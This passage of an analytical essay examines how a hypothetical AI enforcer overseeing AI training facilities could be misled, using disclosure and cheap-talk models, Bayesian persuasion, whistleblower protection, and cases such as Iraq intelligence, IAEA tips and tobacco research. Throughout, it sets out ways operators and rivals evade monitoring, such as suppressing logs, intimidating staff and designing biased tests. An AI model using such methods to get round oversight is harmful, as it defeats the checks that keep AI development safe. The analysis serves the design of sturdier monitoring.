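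posterior after silence = 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.70 × 0.40) = 0.30 / 0.58 ≈ 0.52

This is just over the threshold of 0.5, so the enforcer shuts them all. It catches every breach, but it also shuts 28 lawful facilities, 28 per cent of the total, for lack of records.

Now suppose only half of the facilities keep logs. Thirty-five lawful facilities then have no logs to submit, and the probability that a silent facility is in breach falls to 0.30 / 0.65, or about 0.46. The enforcer leaves every silent facility open, including all 30 in breach.

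| Share of facilities with logs | Probability of a breach after silence | Decision on silent facilities | Lawful facilities shut, out of 100 | Breaches missed, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | Leave open | 0 | 30 |
| 50% | 0.46 | Leave open | 0 | 30 |
| 60% | 0.52 | Shut | 28 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.81 | Shut | 7 | 0 |
| All | 1.00 | Shut | 0 | 0 |

When half the facilities keep logs, the enforcer makes the same decisions as it would if logs did not exist. At 60 per cent it does little better, because it makes 28 wrongful closures instead of missing 30 breaches, and at its threshold of 0.5 it weights the two errors equally. It avoids both kinds of error only when every facility keeps logs.

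An operator's silence is evidence of a breach, and its strength depends on how many lawful operators could have produced logs. If a share *r* of facilities keep logs, silence is 1 / (1 − *r*) times as likely from a facility in breach as from a lawful one, so it doubles the odds of a breach when half of facilities keep them. The enforcer needs a factor of about 2.3 to act, which silence alone provides once roughly 57 per cent of facilities keep logs. The flat power reading quadruples the odds, so together with silence it would easily justify closure even if only half of facilities kept logs.

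Secrecy has the same effect as missing records. If 80 per cent of facilities keep logs but a quarter of the lawful ones with logs withhold them for fear of exposing trade secrets, 60 per cent of lawful operators show logs, and the enforcer closes facilities that show none. If 30 per cent of the lawful ones with logs withhold them, only 56 per cent of lawful operators show logs, and every facility in breach escapes closure.

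### What a party gains from scarce records

An operator planning a breach would therefore want lawful operators to lack logs too, so that its own silence looks ordinary. Losing only its own logs would help it little, because it was going to stay silent anyway. It could openly press a standards body to let data centres delete their logs after a week, or promote equipment that does not record them. Many lawful operators might join in because storage costs money and customers like confidentiality.

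The share of facilities with logs would probably not stay near the tipping point of 57 per cent. Above that share, a lawful operator without logs loses its facility, so it has a strong reason to start keeping them, and each operator that does so makes missing logs stronger evidence against the rest. Below it, the enforcer does not penalise operators for producing no logs, so nobody needs to pay for logging. An industry could settle on either side of the tipping point, and a modest amount of early lobbying might decide which. An enforcer could avoid this uncertainty by making logs compulsory, but it would then have to detect and punish operators who failed to keep them.

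*Covert learning and disclosure* (Escudé, 2023) models a party that chooses what to find out and has limited room to misreport it. In equilibrium, the party never deceives anyone about what it finds, and influences the decision only by choosing not to learn some things. If an operator never runs the measurement that would reveal a breach, an enforcer could force it to disclose everything it knows and still not learn of the breach.

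If an operator keeps a log from being written, a random draw from the existing records would not contain it, so by that test for capture the operator has changed nothing. A fairer test would use the records that would have existed if the operator had not worked to prevent them, but investigators would find those even harder to reconstruct than a hidden file.

Records can also be out of date. A log from March cannot show what happened in a run that began in April. *Dynamic Disclosure with(out) Timestamps* studies evidence about facts that change over time. If evidence carries no date, a party may save good evidence and show it later as if it were fresh. If dates are reliable, the party eventually shows bad evidence too, but only once it is too old to lower anyone's opinion of the party's current state. An enforcer should therefore insist on dated logs and treat an operator's frankness about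 last year as weak evidence of its conduct now.

### Whether people are suspicious enough

All of these models assume that the decision maker works out what silence implies. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this assumption in a laboratory game much like the example with five risk levels. One player, the sender, saw a whole number from 1 to 5 and could either show it to a second player, the receiver, or leave the message blank, but could not lie. The receiver then guessed the number and earned more for a more accurate guess, while the sender earned more for a higher guess. In theory, senders should show every number above 1, and receivers should read a blank message as a 1.

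Senders showed favourable numbers and withheld unfavourable ones, so the unravelling stopped partway. When the experimenters asked players what they expected of each other, many receivers thought the withheld numbers were more favourable than they were, and receivers mostly acted on their stated beliefs. How much senders withheld depended closely on how they expected receivers to respond. Those expectations were right on average, so senders anticipated the receivers' mistake and took advantage of it.

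In the example with five levels, if the enforcer always treated silence as level 3, facilities at levels 4 and 5 would stay silent. Their average level would be 4.5, so the enforcer would underestimate their risk by an average of 1.5 levels, and the most dangerous operators would benefit most.

Jin and colleagues found this excess trust when receivers did not get repeated feedback. A world enforcer might not get much either. It learns what a silent operator was hiding only if it later inspects the facility, which it may never do if it has wrongly let the facility stay open. It could give itself feedback by inspecting some silent operators' facilities at random and recording what it found.

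The players in a laboratory game may have had little training in this sort of reasoning, whereas designers could program an enforcer to do the calculation every time. That would correct for excessive trust, but the enforcer would still need data on how many lawful facilities keep logs. If half of the lawful facilities kept none, an enforcer that applied only the experiment's lesson and treated all silence as guilt would wrongly shut 35 of every 100 facilities.

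### How suspicion affects what groups investigate

If a decision maker holds silence against a group, the group has a reason to look for evidence it can present. Lefebvre and Martimort (2026), in *A Demand-Side Driven Explanation of Niche Lobbying*, use this to explain why lobbies specialise. In their model, a policy depends on several separate questions, such as how much damage a pollutant does and how much it would cost to restrict it. Each group secretly decides how hard to research each question. Research reveals either the true answer or nothing, and a group can hide what it finds but cannot fake it.

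Suppose that ecological damage is equally likely to be severe or mild. An environmental group has a 60 per cent chance of learning which it is, and will publish only if the damage is severe. If no one else is studying the question, the group's silence lowers the probability of severe damage from 0.5 to 0.2 / 0.7, or about 0.29. Suppose an industry group also studies the question, with the same chance of learning the answer, and will publish only if the damage is mild. If both groups are silent, either could be withholding a finding, and the probability stays at 0.5.

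A group that is the only one researching a question therefore loses more when it has no evidence to show. Proof of severe damage would raise the probability by 0.71 if the environmental group worked alone, but by only 0.5 if it shared the question, so it researches harder alone. It also gains more from researching a question on which the policymaker expects to hear from it. For questions of similar importance and prior odds, Lefebvre and Martimort find a stable outcome in which each group specialises in its own question.

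The groups would prefer not to do this research at all. In the model, policy moves in proportion to the policymaker's beliefs, so what a group gains when it finds good news is exactly offset, on average, by what it loses when it is silent. Research therefore costs money without changing the average policy. Each group would be better off if it could promise to do no research, but nobody could see whether it kept the promise. If the policymaker believed it, the group would be tempted to research in secret and publish any good news. *Private Experimentation, Data Truncation, and Verifiable Disclosure* (2023) describes a related result from Emeric Henry's 2009 model, in which a party whose research is hidden may do more of it to counter the suspicion that it is showing only selected results.

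This suggests that a suspicious enforcer could push interested parties into learning more, which would be a benefit. But the result may not carry over to the facility. The enforcer there makes a yes-or-no decision and leaves the facility open at its prior of 0.3, so an operator in breach can only lose by letting evidence come to light, rather than break even on average. The operator may also have a means of commitment that the lobbies lack. A lobby cannot easily prove that it has done no research, but an operator can let inspectors confirm that its equipment cannot store logs.

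Lefebvre and Martimort suggest requiring groups to disclose their research activity as well as its results, so that a decision maker can distinguish a lack of evidence from a lack of searching. For the enforcer, the equivalent would be a public register of which facilities keep logs. A listed facility could no longer pass for one without logs, so if it stayed silent, the enforcer could infer that its logs were damaging. But the register would also give unlisted facilities an official excuse for silence, and operators planning a breach would want to stay off it. The enforcer would then have to treat the choice to keep no logs as grounds for suspicion, or send inspectors to those facilities first.

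## Threat reports and accusations that cannot be checked

The rival state in the facility example may have no logs or photographs, only a claim that a source inside the facility has seen a banned training run. If the enforcer cannot question the source, it cannot verify the claim. Economists call unverifiable claims cheap talk when the speaker loses nothing by making them. Treating silence as suspicious doesn't help here, because a rival that knows nothing can make the same claim as one that knows a great deal.

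If the rival wants the facility shut whether or not it is lawful, it would accuse a lawful facility too, so its accusation should leave the enforcer's probability of a breach at 0.3. *Lecture 4* of an MIT course on game theory (Wolitzky, 2024) lists this among the cases in which cheap talk conveys nothing. An accusation is informative only if the accuser would sometimes prefer the enforcer to do nothing, for instance because it fears that a wrongful closure would wreck the agreement.

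### How much a biased adviser can convey

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models an adviser and a decision maker whose interests only partly align. The adviser knows the true state of affairs and sends a message to the decision maker, who doesn't know it and then chooses an action that affects them both. Crawford and Sobel found that the adviser can credibly report only which of several ranges the truth lies in.

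Suppose a facility's danger is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the rival knows the figure. The enforcer chooses how tightly to restrict the facility, also from 0 to 1, and wants the restriction to equal the danger. The rival has a bias of 0.1, meaning it wants the restriction to be 0.1 higher than the danger. Each party's loss is the square of the gap between the actual restriction and the one it wants.

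Exact figures cannot survive. If the enforcer believed them, a rival that knew the danger was 0.4 would report 0.5. If the enforcer responded by subtracting 0.1 from every report, the rival would add 0.2. But the rival can credibly say either "low" or "high", provided that the boundary between them is in the right place. If "low" means between 0 and *x*, the enforcer's best response is the middle of that range, *x*/2. Its best response to "high" is (*x* + 1)/2. At the boundary, the rival must be indifferent between the two, so the restriction it wants there, *x* + 0.1, must lie halfway between them:

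x + 0.1 = (2x + 1) / 4, so x = 0.3

The enforcer therefore sets a restriction of 0.15 when the report is "low" and 0.65 when it is "high". When the danger is 0.3, the rival wants a restriction of 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both.

The scale has no room for a third message. The same indifference condition, which Wolitzky works out for any number of messages, makes each range wider than the one below it by four times the bias, or 0.4 here. Three ranges would have a combined width of at least 1.2, but the scale is only 1 long. At a bias of 0.25, even two ranges do not fit, so the enforcer learns nothing.

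| Rival's bias | Most messages that survive | Boundaries between them | Share of the enforcer's uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13 and 0.47 | 81% |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.3 | 63% |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.1 | 27% |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | None | 0% |

The last column measures uncertainty by variance, the average squared error of the enforcer's best guess. It shows the most that talk can achieve. Talk may also achieve nothing, because there is always an equilibrium in which the enforcer ignores the rival and the rival has no reason to say anything meaningful.

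An accuser's report is more precise when it says the danger is low than when it says the danger is high. If the accuser's bias is 0.1, a report of "low" narrows the danger to a range 0.3 wide, while "high" leaves a range 0.7 wide. An enforcer should therefore take notice when a hostile state says that a facility is fairly safe.

The rival's bias also hurts the rival itself. If it could commit to reporting the exact danger, its average loss would be 0.01, because the restriction would always be 0.1 below the one it wanted. With only two credible messages, its average loss is about 0.04. *Understanding influence in informational lobbying* (Awad, 2024) describes this as a commitment problem that constrains interest groups, because their incentive to misrepresent hinders them even when they have something true to say.

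This assumes the enforcer knows how biased the rival is. If the enforcer believes the bias is 0.1 but it is really 0.2, the rival will say "high" whenever the danger exceeds 0.2. The one facility in ten whose danger is between 0.2 and 0.3 then gets a restriction of 0.65 instead of 0.15. A state could therefore gain by appearing more moderate than it is.

### When the decision is yes or no

A moderately biased accuser can do better still when the enforcer can only shut a facility or leave it open. Suppose the enforcer would shut every facility with a danger above 0.6 if it could measure danger itself, while the accuser, a rival, would shut every one above 0.4. The rival says "shut it" whenever the danger is above 0.4. Those facilities have an average danger of 0.7, so an enforcer that goes by the average shuts them all. They include the facilities between 0.4 and 0.6, a fifth of the total,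 which it would have left open if it had known their danger. The enforcer does as the rival asks even though it knows the rival's strategy, because ignoring the rival would lead to worse decisions.

If the rival wanted to shut every facility above 0.1, the facilities it named would have an average danger of only 0.55, and the enforcer would ignore its accusations. As in Herlem and Swank's model of withheld evidence, a party whose aims are close to the enforcer's poses a greater risk than one whose aims are further away.

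An enforcer with one inspection team may learn more by asking the rival which of two facilities is more dangerous. Wolitzky gives a similar example from the economists Archishman Chakraborty and Rick Harbaugh, in which a seller has two goods and a buyer will take at most one. The seller wants a sale and doesn't mind which good it is, so it can honestly say which is better, and this raises the chance of a sale from a half to two thirds. If the two facilities' dangers are independent and equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, an honest answer raises the enforcer's estimate of the danger at the facility named from 1/2 to 2/3 and lowers its estimate for the other to 1/3.

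Wolitzky questions how robust this is, because even a slight preference between the two goods could determine what the seller says. A rival state would probably have such a preference, and might name the facility whose secrets it most wanted inspectors to expose.

### Paying to be believed

An accusation can become credible if it costs something to make. Jan Potters and Frans van Winden showed this for lobbying in a 1992 article that treats the decision to lobby as a signal. The cost has to be one that a group with a good case will pay and a group with a bad case won't.

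Suppose closing a facility is worth 10 to the rival if the facility is in breach, and 3 if it is lawful, since closure would still hurt a competitor. If a formal accusation costs the rival 5, the rival accuses only facilities in breach, and the enforcer can safely believe the accusation. The rival would accuse every facility if accusations were free, and none if they cost more than 10.

A cost of 2 is too low to deter false accusations. If the enforcer always believed accusations, the rival would gain 1 from each false one. If the rival accused every facility, the enforcer would ignore it and the rival would waste its money. The stable outcome lies in between. Of 100 facilities, the rival accuses all 30 in breach and 30 of the 70 lawful ones, and the enforcer acts on two thirds of the accusations. It shuts 20 facilities in breach and 20 lawful ones, and misses 10 breaches. The accusations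 leave the enforcer no better off. It makes 30 errors, as many as if it ignored the rival, but 20 of them are now wrongful closures instead of missed breaches.

The money need not go to the enforcer, so a ban on paying it would still allow this sort of signal. *On Cheap Talk and Burned Money* (Kartik, 2005) builds on work by David Austen-Smith and Jeffrey Banks on advisers who visibly destroy some of their own wealth, which can let them convey more than talk alone. A state might instead give up secrecy about how good its satellites are. Penalties for false reports, which a later section covers, would also mean that a sender loses something by lying, and *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* places such cases on a continuum between cheap talk and verifiable evidence.

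Parties differ in what they can afford. *The costs of interest representation* (Flöthe, 2019) describes a common argument that money helps groups supply information, which would put poor groups at a disadvantage. A fixed price for accusations would have a similar effect. If the price were 5, a small research group that valued stopping a real breach at 4 would not report it, while a great power that valued closing a lawful competitor at 50 would pay to accuse it falsely. Raising the price above 50 would deter the great power's false accusations, but it would also deter nearly everyone else from reporting. The enforcer would need to charge each accuser according to its stake, and accusers would have an incentive to understate their stakes.

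A message that takes money or effort to send may be useful even if it proves nothing. Rasmusen (1993) suggests that people engage in lobbying and protests with no informative content in the hope that a politician will take the issue more seriously and look into it. The politician then acquires independent information. An enforcer could likewise treat an accusation as a reason to inspect a facility rather than shut it, which would make the accuser's honesty matter less.

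### Private denunciations in civil wars

Armed groups in civil wars can punish people but often don't know whom to punish. The political scientist Stathis Kalyvas argues in *A Theory of Selective Violence*, a chapter of a 2006 book, that they need detailed information to single out people who help the enemy, and that the most effective way to get it is to ask individuals. Denunciation is therefore central to nearly all civil wars. The armed group and the informant produce the resulting violence together, the group to deter defection and the informant for reasons of their own.

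Those reasons may have nothing to do with the war. *The Ontology of “Political Violence”* (Kalyvas, 2003) collects examples from several centuries in which people used a war to settle private or local conflicts. Eight prominent men were killed in the Philippine province of Iloilo in 1942, during the Japanese occupation, and the historian Alfred McCoy traced all eight killings to prewar election rivalries. In Guatemala, the army told a militia leader in the hamlet of Emol Central to make an example of local "subversives", and the leader picked victims from Kotoh, Emol Central's traditional rival.

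A local man with a grudge decided whom the rule set by the Guatemalan army applied to. An AI enforcer could face the same problem with accusers it had no reason to distrust. If it looked only for bias between great powers, it might believe a report about an American laboratory from an American competitor that wanted its customers or a former employee who wanted revenge. The number of reports about a facility would then depend partly on how many enemies its operator had.

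Kalyvas also expects informants to keep quiet where two armed groups contest an area equally, because they fear that the other side will find out and retaliate. Without their information, selective violence should be rare, but their silence doesn't show that they are loyal. Similarly, an operator that terrified its staff might attract fewer reports than a lawful one with a few disgruntled employees.

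Civil wars are an imperfect guide to this. Denouncers in a village often know the accused personally, and the armed group may care little about killing an innocent person. In a later review, *Micro-Level Studies of Violence in Civil War*, Kalyvas (2012) also describes the assumption that information comes only or mainly from local denunciations as open to revision. A world enforcer would have sensors and records as well, so it should depend less on informants than a militia does.

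### Iraq, 2002 and 2003

States with large intelligence services have also acted on false accusations. In an October 2002 estimate, American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had mobile factories for biological weapons. A presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb found in 2005 that this judgment rested almost entirely on one man, an Iraqi chemical engineer in Germany with the code name Curveball. American military intelligence had circulated nearly 100 reports based on what he told German interrogators, who did not let American intelligence officers interview him. Secretary of State Colin Powell presented his story to the United Nations Security Council in February 2003. The CIA did not question him until a year after the invasion, and then concluded that he had made it up. In 2011 he told the *Guardian* that he had lied to help bring down Saddam Hussein.

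A hundred reports from one person are hardly better evidence than one. Suppose a single report doubles the odds of a breach from 3:7 to 6:7, a probability of 0.46. If an enforcer mistook five retellings of that report for reports from separate sources, it would double the odds five times, to 96:7, a probability of 0.93. The enforcer therefore needs to know where each report came from, but intelligence agencies are reluctant to reveal this.

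American analysts were able to check part of the story against satellite pictures, which showed a wall blocking the route that Curveball said the vehicles took through one site. According to the commission, analysts explained this away by speculating that Iraq had put up a temporary structure to deceive them. The idea was not absurd, because Iraq had deceived inspectors before. But if analysts treat contrary evidence as a sign of concealment, an accused party has no way to clear itself.

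The Iraqi National Congress, an exile group that wanted the United States to overthrow Saddam Hussein, supplied other defectors. One of them, a former Iraqi major, also described mobile laboratories. The Defense Intelligence Agency warned in a May 2002 notice that he was a fabricator, but his claim still appeared in the October estimate and in Powell's speech. Official inquiries reached different conclusions about the group's influence. The Silberman–Robb commission reported that the group's sources had a minimal effect on prewar assessments and that Curveball was not connected to it. In 2006 the Senate Intelligence Committee concluded that the group had tried to influence American policy with false information from defectors, and that some of this information had supported key assessments. The committee's chairman, Pat Roberts, dissented.

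Another allegation, that Iraq had tried to buy uranium from Niger, rested partly on documents that an Italian journalist had given to the American embassy in Rome in October 2002. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites for the United Nations system, received copies in February 2003. Its staff compared them with genuine correspondence from Niger's government and found, among other mistakes, a letter with the name of a foreign minister who had left office more than a decade before its date. On 7 March the agency's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that the documents were not authentic. The Senate committee later found that a State Department analyst had been suspicious months earlier, but the CIA had not examined its copies closely. Britain maintained that it had other intelligence about Iraqi interest in uranium from Niger,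 and a British inquiry under Lord Butler accepted this in 2004.

The forgeries failed because they contained names, dates and signatures that somebody could look up. Curveball's account of vehicles that could be anywhere was much harder to disprove. An enforcer that penalised accusers only for details that turned out to be wrong would teach them to leave details out. It should instead give a vague report less weight from the start than one that names a building, a date and a supplier, because those details can be checked.

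It is hard to say whether these claims changed the decision to invade, because the American government had its own reasons to want Saddam Hussein gone and might have gone to war even with better evidence. Their effect on its assessment of the mobile laboratories is clearer, because that assessment would have had little support without Curveball. An AI enforcer with no wish for war would have lacked one of the pressures that made American officials credulous, but it would still have had to judge a witness it couldn't meet.

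### How nuclear inspectors use states' intelligence

The IAEA is probably the closest existing model for how a world enforcer would receive threat reports. It has inspectors, cameras and laboratories but no spies, so it depends largely on governments for tips about secret sites. Under its statute, members should provide any information they judge would be helpful, so they decide what to share.

The agency says it never takes such information at face value. Yukiya Amano, its director general in 2018, said its staff rigorously review all of it and assess it together with other information to reach an independent conclusion. That September, Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, publicly accused Iran of keeping a secret atomic warehouse in the Turquzabad district of Tehran. Inspectors took samples there in early 2019 and found particles of processed uranium that Iran had not explained.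 Israel was an interested party, but the agency could rely on its own samples instead of Israel's word.

It cannot always do this. In November 2011 the agency published a long account of past Iranian work relevant to nuclear weapons, drawing on its own material and that of more than ten member states. It judged the information credible overall, partly because the separate sources were consistent with each other. Iran called important documents forgeries. For years the agency had complained that some of the states supplying the material would not let it show Iran everything, which made the allegations harder to discuss in detail. Such secrecy protects sources, but it also prevents an innocent party from pointing out a mistake that only that party would notice.

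Checking each tip doesn't correct for bias in which tips arrive. States report on their enemies and seldom on their friends. An enforcer that confirmed every tip before acting could be right each time, and most of the breaches it found could still be by enemies of whichever state had the best spies.

The dispute intensified again on 31 May 2025, when the agency sent its members a report on undeclared nuclear work in Iran, most of it from before the mid-2000s. Iran said the report relied on forged documents from Israel, although inspectors had found uranium particles at three of the four sites. On 12 June the agency's board declared Iran in breach of its obligations, by 19 votes to 3 with 11 abstentions, and Israel attacked Iran the next day. Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, said that week that inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort to build a bomb. Iranian officials still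 accused him of preparing the way for the attack, and in July Iran suspended cooperation with the agency.

Whether or not Iran's complaint was justified, the agency lost access to sites because Iran believed, or found it useful to say, that the other side controlled the agency's evidence. A world enforcer would risk losing access in the same way each time it acted on a tip from a country's rival. It could reduce that risk by stating which findings would stand without anything the rival had supplied.

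### Acting on reports without exposing informants

The best-informed accuser is often an employee, who has more to fear from the operator than a rival state does. The economists Sylvain Chassang and Gerard Padró i Miquel study this problem in *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (2019). In their model, an authority relies on messages it cannot verify from a potential whistleblower to decide when to intervene against someone who may be misbehaving. The accused can threaten to retaliate against the whistleblower if the authority intervenes.

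Suppose only one technician at the facility knows about the banned run, and the enforcer inspects if and only if the technician reports it. The operator threatens to ruin the technician if inspectors ever arrive. An inspection would prove that the technician had talked, so the technician has reason to fear the threat. If the threat works, the technician stays silent, no inspectors come, and the operator never has to carry it out. An enforcer that inspects whenever it receives a report, and only then, therefore stops receiving reports.

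Chassang and Padró i Miquel propose garbling the information, so that the authority sometimes intervenes without a report and sometimes fails to intervene after one. If the enforcer inspects with a probability of 25 per cent when it receives no report and 75 per cent when it receives one, reporting raises the technician's chance of punishment by 50 percentage points instead of 100. The threat also becomes more burdensome for the operator, since a quarter of the time it would have to ruin a technician who had kept quiet, and then find a new one. However, the enforcer also ignores a quarter of genuine reports and uses some of its inspections on facilities that nobody has accused.

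Garbling also makes false reports less rewarding. A rival that invents a whistleblower raises a facility's inspection risk by only 50 points, and if the facility is lawful, the inspectors should find nothing and leave it open. If the enforcer shut facilities on an accusation alone, the same false report would close the facility. A rival might still think a false report worthwhile, because inspections disrupt work and may expose trade secrets.

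The number of reports is a poor measure of how well a policy works. If reports about a group of facilities fall from 40 a year to 10, the operators may have stopped breaking the rule or started threatening their staff. Chassang and Padró i Miquel show that an authority can still use unverifiable reports to evaluate policies if it accounts for how each policy affects people's willingness to report.

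A field experiment suggests that garbling encourages people to speak. *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations* (Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues, 2023) describes a phone survey that asked 2,245 workers at a large clothing manufacturer in Bangladesh about their direct supervisors. The researchers worked with the manufacturer, whose senior managers, according to VoxDev, wanted to know how much harassment workers suffered. They asked some workers directly, and told others that the system would automatically record a random share of answers as complaints, so that no recorded complaint could prove what a worker had said. Reports of physical harassment rose from 1.5 per cent of workers asked directly to about 6 per cent of those whose answers were garbled, and reports of sexual harassment rose from 1.8 to about 7 per cent. Reports of threatening behaviour, which workers were already more willing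 to report when asked directly, rose from 9.9 to about 14 per cent.

The researchers could subtract the false complaints from the total because they knew how many the system added on average. This works best when many people have something to report. Suppose the system surveys 200 employees at the suspected facility and turns a fifth of the "no" answers into "yes". If nobody reports a breach, the enforcer should expect about 40 complaints. If 20 people report one, it should expect 56, and chance alone would produce at least that many less than one time in a hundred. But if only five people know about the run and all of them report it, the expected total is 44, and chance alone would produce at least that many about a quarter of the time. The survey would protect those five, but the enforcer would learn almost nothing from it. A private channel to the enforcer would serve them better, combined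 with random inspections frequent enough that the arrival of inspectors would not expose anyone who had reported.

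## Choosing which tests are run and which studies are seen

Suppose the rival state stops making accusations and offers to pay for a test of the suspected facility. An independent laboratory runs the test and sends the full result directly to the enforcer, so the rival cannot fake or withhold it. The rival chooses only which test is run, but it can still get a lawful facility shut about 43 per cent of the time.

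This is persuasion by test design, which means influencing a decision by choosing the test while reporting its result truthfully. Economists call it Bayesian persuasion, and the standard model comes from Kamenica and Gentzkow's *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011). Its main example is a prosecutor who must report an investigation's full results to a judge but may choose which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order. The judge initially puts the probability of guilt at 0.3 and convicts if it reaches 0.5, the same figures used for the enforcer.

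### A test that flags too many facilities

Of 100 facilities like this one, 30 are in breach. Without a test, the enforcer leaves all 100 open. With a perfect test, it would shut the 30. The rival wants more closures than that, so it picks a test that flags every facility in breach and also three in every seven lawful ones. The test flags 30 facilities of each kind:

posterior after a flag = (0.3 × 1) / (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5

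That meets the threshold, so the enforcer shuts 60 facilities, twice as many as are in breach. It does this knowing who chose the test, why, and how often the test goes wrong. (If a tie at exactly 0.5 seems too convenient, a test that flags two in five lawful facilities gives a posterior of 0.52 and 58 closures.)

The rival cannot get more than 60 facilities shut. Across all 100 facilities, the enforcer's posteriors must average out at its prior of 0.3, because if it expected the test to raise its estimate on average, it should have raised the estimate already. Here 40 facilities end up at 0 and 60 at 0.5, which averages 0.3. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that this is the only limit Bayes' rule puts on the designer of a test. The rival therefore does best with a test that leaves the enforcer certain that the open facilities are lawful and just suspicious enough of the others to shut them.

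The enforcer gains nothing from the test, because it makes 30 wrongful closures instead of missing 30 breaches, and at a threshold of 0.5 it counts the two errors as equally bad. If the laboratory could have run an accurate test for the same money, the 30 wrongful closures are captured decisions, even though every result was true.

A rival could also defend such a test in public as simple caution, because it never misses a breach. An operator who designed the test would prefer it to err in the other direction. At a threshold of 0.5, the operator does best with no test at all. But at a threshold of 0.1, the enforcer would shut every facility based on its prior alone, so the operator needs a test that clears facilities. The best test for the operator never flags a lawful facility and misses about a quarter of the breaches.

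| Action threshold | Who gains by designing the test | Facilities in breach that the enforcer shuts, out of 30 | Lawful facilities that it shuts, out of 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Rival | 30 | 30 |
| 0.8 | Rival | 30 | 7 or 8 |
| 0.1 | Operator | 22 | 0 |

With the lowest threshold, the enforcer leaves 78 facilities open, and just under 8 of them are in breach. At that threshold, a missed breach is nine times as bad as a wrongful closure. Missing those 8 is therefore as bad for the enforcer as closing all 70 lawful facilities would have been, and the whole benefit of the test again goes to its designer.

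### What the result assumes

Above all, the rival has to control everything the enforcer learns. Kamenica and Gentzkow point out that after a flag, the judge would gain from even a little more information, because the posterior is exactly at the threshold. Suppose the enforcer checks its power meter at each flagged facility. The flat pattern appears at 24 of the 30 facilities in breach and 6 of the 30 lawful ones. The enforcer shuts only the 30 facilities with that pattern and makes 12 errors instead of 30.

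A rival that expected the meter reading would choose a different test. If the test and the meter err independently, the rival could get at most about 43 facilities shut, 17 of them lawful. The enforcer would then make 20 errors, the same number as with the meter alone. So the enforcer keeps the full benefit of an independent instrument, but the rival's test still adds nothing.

Kamenica and Gentzkow show that letting the rival hide the result does not change the outcome, provided that the enforcer knows which test the laboratory ran and can verify whatever the rival does show. The enforcer infers from silence that the result was unfavorable to the rival, just as it does when someone is silent about a known certificate.

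Some dishonesty in the laboratory makes no difference either. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* assumes that the party behind a report can rewrite it with some probability, and that the reader can't tell whether it has. In the facility example, a rival that could rewrite one report in ten would commission a slightly more accurate test, which flags about 37 per cent of lawful facilities instead of 43, and would still get 60 closures. But if the rival could rewrite more than three reports in seven, the posterior after a flag would be below 0.5 even with a perfect test, and the enforcer would ignore the flag. A rival that relies on test design therefore needs a fairly honest laboratory.

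Tests also cost money. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2013) extend the model to tests that cost more the more uncertainty they remove, with uncertainty measured by entropy. This makes near-certainty very expensive, so a rival that had to pay for its test would probably settle for one that misses a few breaches.

The rival can gain by choosing which tests are run because the enforcer makes a yes-or-no decision. If the enforcer instead tightened restrictions in proportion to the probability of a breach, and the rival's gain rose in proportion to the restriction, every test would produce the same average restriction and the rival would gain nothing by choosing among them. Kamenica and Gentzkow give a related example in which a lobby can commission a study for a politician who sets policy on a scale. The lobby does best to pay either for a study that reveals everything or for no study, depending on how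 closely its aims match the politician's. They acknowledge that this result is hard to square with evidence that industry-funded studies tend to favour the industry. One explanation they offer is that the intended readers of such studies are not fully rational.

The calculations above also assume that the enforcer knows how often each test goes wrong. It would have to learn that from research, and an interested party can influence which research it sees.

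### The tobacco industry's strategy

In December 1953 the heads of six American tobacco companies met the public relations firm Hill and Knowlton. A widely read magazine article had reported that smoking caused cancer, and researchers had then produced malignant tumours in mice by painting them with cigarette tar. To respond with research of their own, the companies set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee and hired a well-known geneticist, C. C. Little, to run it. In 1954 the committee sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policymakers a pamphlet that emphasised research favourable to smoking.

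*How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) takes this history mainly from the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, and divides the strategy in two. Selective sharing means passing on other researchers' genuine findings, but only those that favour one's side. Biased production means paying for studies and releasing only the favourable ones. Neither requires anyone to invent a result. The committee also supported Wilhelm Hueper, who had shown convincingly that asbestos causes lung cancer. His finding was useful to tobacco companies because it gave people something else to blame.

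It is hard to tell from the history how much the strategy achieved. Many doctors and legislators smoked, and the industry gave money to politicians, so regulation might have been slow without it. Weatherall and colleagues therefore built a computer model in which the selection of evidence is the only thing that can mislead anyone.

### How selective sharing works in the model

Scientists compare two treatments. The old one works half the time. The new one works, say, 55 per cent of the time, but the scientists know only that its rate is either 55 or 45 per cent. Each scientist starts with a random degree of belief that the new treatment is better. In every round, the scientists who favour it try it on a fixed number of patients, share the results with their neighbours in a network, and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule.

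The policymakers run no studies, and each hears from some of the scientists. They start out sceptical, with an average belief of 0.25 that the new treatment is better. A propagandist sees every scientist's results and forwards those that count against the new treatment to all the policymakers. Weatherall and colleagues varied the number of scientists from 4 to 50, the patients per study from 1 to 1,000 and the new treatment's success rate from 51 to 70 per cent, and ran each version 1,000 times. They looked at what the policymakers believed when the scientists had correctly agreed, with at least 99 per cent confidence, that the new treatment was better.

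Under many settings, the policymakers were by then nearly certain of the opposite. Without the propagandist, they lagged only slightly behind the scientists.

Suppose 20 scientists each treat ten patients per round, with a true success rate of 55 per cent. On average, a study has one more success than failures. But by chance, 26 per cent of studies have more failures than successes, by about three on average. Each round therefore gives the propagandist about five contrary studies, with a combined surplus of 16 failures. A policymaker who also hears from some scientists directly gets an average surplus of one success from each, and so must hear from about 16 of the 20 to offset the propagandist's studies.

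Larger studies give the propagandist fewer misleading results to share. With 100 patients per study, about 13 per cent of results point the wrong way, and with 1,000 patients, fewer than one in a thousand do. A bigger difference between the treatments has the same effect. A fixed research budget is also better spent on a few large studies than on many small ones. When Weatherall and colleagues divided 100 patients per round among increasing numbers of scientists, policymakers who heard no propaganda still reached the truth, but the propagandist became steadily better at misleading those who heard it.

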